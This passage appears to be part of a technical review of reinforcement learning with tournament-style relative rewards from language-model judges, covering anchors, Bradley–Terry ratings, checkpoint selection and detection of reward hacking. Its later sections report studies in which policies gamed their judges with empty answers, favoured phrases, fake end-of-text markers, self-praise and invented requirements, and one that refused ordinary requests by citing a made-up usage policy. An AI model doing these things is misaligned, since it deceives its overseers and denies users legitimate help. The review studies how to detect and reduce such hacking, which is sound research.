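| 4 | 98% | 1 point | 1.4 |

The same improvement in quality is easy to see at the top of the table but undetectable at the bottom. A curve of anchored win rates therefore flattens even if the policy improves at a constant rate, and a developer could mistake the flattening for convergence.

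Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same problem with anchors that are too strong. They compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, using each model in turn as the anchor. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. For an average pair of models, only 45% of the prompts gave different verdicts with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for the best anchor, o3 Mini. At 45%, detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,372 prompts, compared with 617 if every prompt gave different verdicts.

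Mid-ranking models made the best anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, rankings anchored on Gemma 3 27B correlated at 0.96 with the full round-robin ranking, while those anchored on o3 correlated at 0.82. A useful anchor is therefore similar in quality to the models being compared, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues say it has to change as those models improve.

During training, a developer can add a newer checkpoint as a second anchor when the win rate against the first passes about 85%. Comparing the next few checkpoints with both anchors connects the old scale to the new one. A small trial is enough to find a good anchor, because estimates from ten prompts and at least three models correlated above 0.86 with the results on the full set.

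### Matches between checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints with each other avoids relying on a fixed anchor that has become too weak to tell them apart. The developer can fit a Bradley–Terry rating to each checkpoint so that the differences between ratings match the comparison results as closely as possible. Under this model, the odds of winning multiply across successive checkpoints. If each checkpoint beats the one before it 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at each step and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 over two steps, so the third checkpoint should beat the first 2.25/3.25 ≈ 69% of the time.

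A direct match between the first and third checkpoints tests this prediction. A result near 50% suggests that the policy is circling, which can happen when the judge's preferences form a cycle. With 400 prompts per match, the margin of error is about ±6 points for the prediction and ±5 for the direct result, so a gap of 19 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the margins double and the evidence is much weaker.

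The ratings can hide this. Suppose the second checkpoint wins 60% of comparisons with the first, the third wins 60% against the second, and the third wins 50% against the first. The fitted ratings rise with each checkpoint, predicting a 53% win rate for each step and 57% for the third checkpoint against the first. A plot of the ratings would show steady progress, although the third checkpoint is no better than the first in a direct match. The developer should therefore compare the predicted win rates with the observed ones.

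A trade-off between prompts can produce a result near 50% even when the judge is consistent. Suppose that both updates improve the answers on 50% of the prompts and both make them worse on 30%. On another 10%, the second checkpoint's answer is best and the third's is worst. On the last 10%, the first checkpoint's answer is best and the second's is worst. The win rates are again 60%, 60% and 50%, but the judge's verdicts are consistent on every prompt.

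The developer can distinguish the two cases by looking at the three verdicts for each prompt. If the verdicts form a cycle on many prompts, and the cycles persist when the judge repeats its comparisons, the judge's preferences are cyclic. If there are few cycles, the policy is improving on some prompts and getting worse on others, and reading those prompts should show which.

Cyclic preferences also cause a problem when checkpoints are compared against a single anchor, because their ranking can depend on which anchor the developer chose. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this for rankings of different models, and obtained more robust rankings from a round-robin with Bradley–Terry ratings. A full round-robin among many checkpoints requires many comparisons, but the paper also proposes a version based on Swiss tournaments that needs fewer.

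### Checkable tasks, benchmarks and human review

A program can check some parts of an open-ended task. For a travel plan, it can test whether the plan stays within the budget, whether each museum is open at the planned time, and whether the trains exist. These checks don't measure whether the plan is pleasant, but they apply the same standard throughout training and don't rely on a judge that the plan's style could mislead.

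An out-of-domain benchmark tests whether the improvement extends to prompts from a different source. For research reports, the most relevant example here is Deep Research Bench. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, collected its 100 tasks from experts in 22 fields, half of them in Chinese and half in English. A judge reads each new report next to a fixed reference report from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research and scores both on criteria written for that task. The final score is

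100 × (new report's score) / (new report's score + reference's score),

so 50 means equal quality. This scale is compressed near the top. If the judge marks out of 10 and gives the reference an 8, a new report with a 9 scores 52.9 and a perfect one scores only 55.6.

Human review is the most direct check on the judge, but human readers also disagree. Du and colleagues had three experts score each of four agents' reports on the 50 Chinese tasks. The experts agreed with each other on which of two reports was better in 68.4% of cases, and the automatic method agreed with the experts in 71.3%. The researchers left 13 tasks out of their task-by-task correlations because the experts' scores were too inconsistent. People also can't read enough reports to evaluate every checkpoint, so a developer might have them review the final candidates and a sample of the judge's verdicts.

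### Tournament-GRPO's results

For their evaluation on Deep Research Bench, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on research prompts from the earlier DR Tulu project and gave it tools to search and read the web. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven items for each prompt. The policy wrote eight reports per prompt, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them. That model also judged the main benchmark results, in place of the Gemini-2.5-Pro judge that Du and colleagues used.

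The experiments compared ten tournament settings with six other ways of calculating the reward. In four of the six, the judge scored each report on its own, giving either one overall score or one score per rubric item, and the algorithm was GRPO or Dr. GRPO. The fifth used GDPO, also with a score for each rubric item, but normalised the components of the reward separately. The sixth was a round-robin in which each report's reward was its win rate within the group. Every method also included the format reward. The untrained model scored 32.13.

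| Reward | After the first pass (step 600) | After the second pass (step 1,100) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, one overall score | 35.95 | 37.38 | +1.43 |
| Dr. GRPO, score per rubric item | 36.97 | 37.51 | +0.54 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 | −6.46 |
| GRPO, score per rubric item | 42.79 | 41.20 | −1.59 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 | +10.10 |
| Round-robin win rate | 46.25 | 50.57 | +4.32 |
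| Heats of two, 1 repeat | 42.40 | 50.20 | +7.80 |
| Heats of two, 2 repeats | 51.01 | 52.96 | +1.95 |
| Heats of two, 3 repeats | 52.28 | 47.81 | −4.47 |
| Heats of two, 4 repeats | 46.33 | 55.04 | +8.71 |
| Heats of two, 8 repeats | 46.98 | 53.84 | +6.86 |
| Heats of four, 1 repeat | 48.79 | 53.14 | +4.35 |
| Heats of four, 2 repeats | 49.99 | 53.64 | +3.65 |
| Heats of four, 3 repeats | 42.60 | 46.04 | +3.44 |
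| Heats of four, 4 repeats | 49.90 | 50.32 | +0.42 |
| Heats of four, 8 repeats | 41.17 | 55.09 | +13.92 |

The tournaments clearly improved the model by this judge's standards. All ten settings scored far above the untrained model at both checkpoints, and their average rose from 47.1 to 51.8. OpenAI's commercial research agent scored 46.98 and Google's scored 48.88, but a different judge graded them, so we can't conclude that the 7-billion-parameter model outperforms them.

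The main claim is a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, which is the difference between the best tournament result (55.09) and the round-robin (50.57). But GDPO scored slightly higher than the round-robin after the second pass, so the gain over the strongest baseline is 4.38 points.

This correction matters less than the fact that 55.09 is the best result from ten tournament settings, whereas the round-robin and GDPO had one setting each. The ten results after the second pass have a standard deviation of 3.1. If all ten settings were equally good and their results differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or 56.6, which is higher than the actual best. The average tournament setting beat GDPO by 1.1 points, and four of the ten scored below both GDPO and the round-robin.

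The results also don't show which setting is best, because Yang and colleagues trained only once with each. Across the ten settings, the correlation between scores after the first and second passes is about zero. The setting that ranked last after the first pass ranked first after the second, while the one that had ranked first dropped to ninth. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, about as large as the headline gain. Averaging four runs of each method would reduce this to 2.1, but those eight runs would take roughly 14,000 to 29,000 GPU-hours, based on the compute use reported in the paper.

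### Later checkpoints and other judges

Yang and colleagues attribute the changes between the two passes to the quality of the reports. They argue that reports differ greatly early in training and heats of two quickly eliminate the weak ones, while heats of four better separate the more similar reports that the policy writes later. The averages don't support this explanation. Heats of two averaged 47.8 after the first pass, compared with 46.5 for heats of four, and were still slightly ahead after the second, at 52.0 compared with 51.6.

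Their training curves follow some of the runs to step 1,600. With heats of two, the score rose from 50.20 to 51.91 with one repeat and from 53.84 to 55.34 with eight, but fell from 55.04 to 54.46 with four. With heats of four and four repeats, it rose from 50.32 to 52.16. The three runs with heats of two changed much less in this stage than between the first two checkpoints, which suggests that they were levelling off on the benchmark. The run with heats of four gained more than before (1.84 points, compared with 0.42), so it may still have been improving.

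Three further experiments also favor tournaments over pointwise scores. One used a smaller policy with 3 billion parameters, and another replaced the training judge with Qwen3-30B-A3B. In both of these, four tournament settings beat both versions of GRPO with pointwise scores at both checkpoints. With the smaller policy, three repeats gave the best result after the second pass, although they had given the two worst results with the larger policy. This is another sign that the differences between tournament settings are mostly noise. Neither of these two experiments included GDPO or the round-robin.

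In the third experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B evaluated models trained with the original judge. After the first pass, four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round-robin, 33.5 for GDPO and 14.1 for the untrained model. This is the best evidence that tournaments can do better than a round-robin, because the evaluator had no part in the training. But it covers only the first pass, and the headline gain comes from the second.

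They also repeated this evaluation three times, found standard deviations of at most 0.1 points, and concluded that the improvements are stable. The repeats used the same trained models, so they show that the evaluation is repeatable but don't show whether another training run would give the same result. The evaluation may also depend on details that the paper doesn't explain. In the experiment with the replaced training judge, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.6 instead of 14.1, apparently with the same evaluator.

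On a second benchmark, HealthBench-Professional, the untrained model scored 47.3 and the round-robin 51.7. The four tournament settings scored between 51.1 and 52.5, and only one beat the round-robin. All four outscored every pointwise method, the best of which scored 50.6.

The experiments give good evidence that tournaments work better than GRPO with pointwise scores from the same judge when both train for the same number of steps. The advantage of tournaments over a round-robin is plausible but uncertain. Training time also differs between methods for the same number of steps. The first pass took an average of 11.5 hours with pointwise scores, 60 to 73 hours with one to four tournaments in heats of two, and 89 hours with the round-robin. GDPO may therefore have finished its second pass, with a score of 50.71, before any of these tournament runs had finished its first.

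### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score is biased upward because it is partly luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50% against an anchor and each is compared with it 400 times, the best of them will score about 54% on average. The developer therefore needs one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and another to evaluate it. Yang and colleagues used Deep Research Bench both to analyse the tournament settings and to report the final result, so their best score probably includes some of this luck.

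The following rule keeps the two purposes separate:

1. Before training, set aside 400 prompts for selection and another 400 for the final test. Choose a judge that the training doesn't use.
2. Start with the untrained model as the current best. At regular intervals, compare the newest checkpoint with the current best on the selection prompts, showing each pair in both orders.
3. Replace the current best if the new checkpoint wins at least 55% of the comparisons, also beats the previous best, and does no worse on checkable tasks.
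4. Stop when five checkpoints in a row have failed to replace the current best.
5. Compare the selected checkpoint with the untrained model and any rival method on the final test prompts, once, and report that result.

Comparing each new checkpoint with the current best, rather than with the checkpoint just before it, allows small gains to add up. If each checkpoint beats the last only 52% of the time, the advantage is too small to detect in one step. After five steps, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a win rate of 60% over the current best, which a test with 400 prompts would almost always detect. The match against the previous best guards against a policy that moves in circles, repeatedly replacing the current best without improving.

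Even with the 55% threshold, if the policy has stopped improving, a new checkpoint has about a 2% chance of replacing the current best by luck in each comparison, and about a one in five chance of this happening at least once in ten comparisons. Such a mistake does little harm, because the new checkpoint is about as good as the old one and the final test doesn't reuse the lucky result.

The rule selects a checkpoint from one run. To show that one training method is better than another, the developer has to apply the rule to runs with several seeds for each method, and try the same number of settings for both. If the developer changes the training after seeing the final test result, the test prompts have become part of the selection, and the next final test needs new ones.

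## How can reward hacking be seen when every reward is relative?

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting faults in its calculation instead of doing the task better. With an absolute reward, the usual warning sign is that training reward rises while held-out performance stalls or falls. When answers are compared only within their group, the average win rate stays at 1/2 even if the policy has learned to exploit the judge, so this sign never appears in the training log. A developer has to inspect the answers for hacking or judge them in a different way.

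### How a shared flaw cancels out

Suppose a judge of travel plans likes the phrase "carefully checked for your comfort". Between two equally good plans, it picks the one with the phrase 80% of the time. If both plans contain the phrase, or neither does, each wins half the time. When a share f of the policy's plans contain it, the expected win rates are

with the phrase: 0.5f + 0.8(1 − f)

without it: 0.2f + 0.5(1 − f).

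The last column of the table shows what a pointwise judge with the same weakness would log if it gave every plan a base score of 0.60 and added 0.10 for the phrase.

| Plans with the phrase | Their win rate | Win rate of the others | Average win rate | Average pointwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
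| 100% | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |

While some plans contain the phrase and others don't, sorting the saved plans by reward can reveal the link between the phrase and winning. Once every plan contains the phrase, the rewards no longer show this link, because there are no plans without it to compare against. The rewards then look the same as in a run where the judge doesn't favor the phrase.

Training won't remove the phrase either. If all eight plans in a group contain it, it gives none of them an advantage or disadvantage. A plan without it wins only about 20% of its comparisons, so the update makes such plans even rarer.

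Pointwise scores don't prevent this, because the extra 0.10 also cancels out of the advantages once all the plans have earned it. But the logged average has risen from 0.61 to 0.70. The developer could mistake this for real progress, but can at least check it against another measure.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed this kind of cancellation with accept-or-reject rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using judges that sometimes accept empty answers such as "{" or "Thought process:". One judge accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems. If it accepts 20% of all answers early in training, this empty answer has an expected advantage of 0.61 − 0.20 = +0.41 before any division by s. Once nearly every answer is "Thought process:", the group mean is also about 0.61 and the advantage is close to zero. After that, only a pattern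 that the judge accepts more often can gain, and in several runs a second pattern did overtake the first.

They could also predict which flaw the policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product was the first exploited in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the judge's acceptance rate alone picked the right pattern in six. However, they had first taught the model these patterns, because it almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers). For a judge that compares answers, a similar forecast could multiply how often the starting policy uses a phrase by how much the phrase raises an answer's chance of winning, but the study didn't test this.

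### Checks that make the flaw visible again

The simplest check is to compare how often a feature appears in the model's answers during training with how often it appeared in the starting model's. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues sampled 200 answers and counted the wrong answers that the judge had accepted and that fit each known pattern. They recorded exploitation when a pattern's share was at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive samples. Comparing with the starting model, rather than the previous checkpoint, also catches slow growth.

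A developer who doesn't know which signs of reward hacking to look for can list the phrases whose frequency has risen most since the start of training and read some of the answers that contain them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a flaw that such a list would reveal. An automatic optimiser rewrote a model's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the preamble added nothing of substance. The optimiser changed the prompt rather than the model's parameters, but reinforcement learning could reward the same trick.

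A more frequent phrase isn't necessarily a hack. Plans may mention opening hours more often because the policy has learned to check them. The developer can test this by having the judge compare old and new answers:

1. Compare new plans with saved plans from the starting model. In the example, the new plans win 80% of the time if none of the old ones contain the phrase.
2. Add the phrase to the old plans, without changing anything else, and repeat the comparisons.
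3. If the new plans' win rate falls to 50%, the phrase explains their whole advantage. If it falls only to 65%, the new plans have some other advantage too.

The first step alone can't distinguish hacking from improvement. For the same reason, a rising win rate against a frozen anchor is weak evidence of improvement if the training judge also does the evaluation. The editing test works best for features that are easy to add or remove, such as a phrase or a closing summary. It can also reveal padding when every answer is equally padded and length therefore no longer correlates with reward within the group.

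### When two judges move apart

A second judge can reveal flaws that the developer hasn't thought of. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with two kinds of reward model. A "gold" model stood in for human preferences and labelled the data for training weaker proxy models. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

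R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4, and is back at its starting value at a KL divergence of about 55.

The formula can't replace the second judge, because fitting α and β requires gold scores. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the 2022 study also left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

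Overoptimisation also occurs when a policy is trained on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the policy's win rates as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

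Recent experiments with language-model judges produced similar curves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. On the medical benchmark, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

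They treat divergence between the two curves, rather than a gap alone, as the warning sign. A judge that scores every answer ten points too high creates a gap from the start, but this constant error can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The second judge's errors might still change as the policy's style changes, so they also looked at which rubric items the training judge wrongly credited.

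For within-group win rates, the developer can have both judges compare the same new answers with the same saved ones. In the travel example, the training judge would prefer the new plans 80% of the time, while a judge unaffected by the phrase would prefer them 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues estimate that their second judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but the cost is manageable if the developer uses the second judge only on occasional samples.

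In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit at each checkpoint and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

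Even after training with the stronger judge, other judges preferred the starting model's answers when they evaluated overall quality without the rubric. The trained model covered more rubric items but was less accurate and less concise. A second judge that uses the same rubric can therefore miss the rubric's faults.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs the rubric but not a second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. This measure doesn't depend on the average reward, so it might also work for tournaments judged with a rubric.

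If the prompts have known answers, those answers can replace the second judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths with judges that didn't see the correct solutions. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on held-out problems rose by at most four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measures hacking as a decline in the accuracy of the judge's verdicts during training. Developers of open-ended systems could do something similar by mixing in some prompts with checkable answers.

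### Whether relative rewards reduce hacking

Some evidence from image generation suggests that comparisons make hacking less severe. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with pointwise scores from two existing reward models, UnifiedReward and HPSv2. With UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160.

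They attribute both failures to an "illusory advantage". Images generated from the same prompt often look similar and get almost equal scores, and GRPO magnifies the tiny gaps when it divides by s, as described earlier. Training then pushes the policy toward differences that hardly matter, including darkness if the reward model scores dark images slightly higher.

To test this, they kept UnifiedReward but rewarded each image by its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it outscored. The drift towards dark images became much weaker. The full Pref-GRPO method also uses win rates, but takes them from a different model that compares two images directly.

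| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

The test is good evidence that the form of the reward affected the drift, because the reward model stayed the same. But turning scores into win rates accounts for only 0.7 of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point lead over pointwise scores on UniGenBench, which tests whether images match their prompts. Most of the lead came with the different reward model. The aesthetic score, which was not used in training, also rose in the run that produced dark images, so an independent measure can miss a flaw that a person would easily see.

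The explanation is less convincing than the result, because win rates also magnify tiny gaps. If eight images score 0.800, 0.801 and so on up to 0.807, the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53 with either pointwise scores or win rates. But if the top score is 0.900 instead of 0.807, pointwise GRPO gives that image an advantage of +2.64, while win rates still give it +1.53. Win rates therefore remove the extra reward for making an image much darker than necessary to win. This could slow the drift, but the darker image still wins if the reward model always prefers it.

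If this is why the drift weakened, the benefit should carry over to features of text that vary by degree, such as length or the number of headings, but less so to a phrase that is either present or absent. GOPO and RLRR also replaced scores with ranks when training text models, but the gains described earlier were in answer quality rather than resistance to hacking.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about text. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained two smaller judges on its verdicts, one that reasons before deciding and one that doesn't. These agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% and 90.0% of test pairs, respectively. The researchers then used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding each answer by its win rate against the others in its group.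 The average reward couldn't change, so they tracked progress by comparing the model's answers with GPT-4o's.

The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking when the gold judge evaluated it. So win rates didn't prevent hacking, even with a judge that was right about nine times out of ten on ordinary answers.

The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge also did well according to the gold judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%. But the Llama policy had learned to manipulate judges. Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers and repeated claims about their own quality. They also included made-up requirements that the answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

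The invented requirements work especially well in comparisons because they can make the other answer look worse. With pointwise scores, an answer can't affect its rivals' rewards this way. In what Gao and colleagues call a zero-sum tournament, making a rival lose is as useful as writing a better answer. This fits the earlier finding in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers. A similar Llama policy trained with pointwise scores reached 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on hard prompts. But its judge was smaller, so the difference may not be due to comparisons.

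Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't rule out hacking. The judges in this experiment weren't very independent, since OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and the training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b. Counting end-of-text markers would probably have exposed the manipulation. In the pointwise run, the policy refused ordinary requests by citing a made-up usage policy, so counting refusals would have exposed this. Liu and colleagues found that strategy by reading the answers.

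### Remedies

Changing the scoring standard at every training step reduces the reward for exploiting any single flaw. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly drop 30–50% of the rubric items from the reward at each step. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining items, so the comparison between them stays fair. With the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, dropping about half of the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. That score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method, so dropping items slowed the hacking but didn't stop it.

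A more secure approach lets a program decide the main outcome and uses comparisons only among answers with the same outcome. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, a coding model compares attempts that all passed the tests, or attempts that all failed. It never compares a pass with a failure. The comparison result becomes a score q between −1 and 1, and the rewards are

passed: 1 + a₁q, failed: a₀q, with a₀ + a₁ < 1.

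The last condition guarantees that every passing attempt earns more than every failing one. In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so only failed attempts received a comparison score. These could earn at most 0.15, while a passing attempt always earned 1, so a failed attempt that impressed the judge could outrank only other failures.

The limit also depends on how the algorithm calculates advantages. These experiments used a leave-one-out baseline without dividing by s, so the best attempt in a group of eight failures has an advantage of at most about 0.17, compared with about 1 for a single passing attempt among seven failures. Dividing by s would enlarge the small differences in an all-failed group to full size, and the judge's mistakes would again have a large effect.

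On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, comparing failed attempts raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps, and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. Random scores of the same size gave 30.9% at 270 steps, so the judge's preferences seem to have mattered. The gains are modest, and the reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points come from evaluating the same trained models repeatedly, not from repeating the training.

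Using the policy as its own judge adds a risk. An update that makes the policy write a certain phrase more often changes the same parameters it uses for judging, so the policy may also start to rate answers with that phrase higher. Rescoring old and new answers with the current policy could then hide the problem, because its judging standard would have changed too. The experiment reduced this risk by removing the policy's reasoning from the attempts and instructing the judge to ignore style and confidence. The judge also saw a correct solution that the policy couldn't see while writing its attempts.

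Even so, the policy's agreement with an outside model declined somewhat late in training, though its test results kept improving. A developer can check for such a change by having a frozen copy of the starting model judge some of the same pairs. If the frozen copy's verdicts increasingly differ from the current policy's, the policy's standard has changed. Test results or human readers can then help decide whether the new standard is better.
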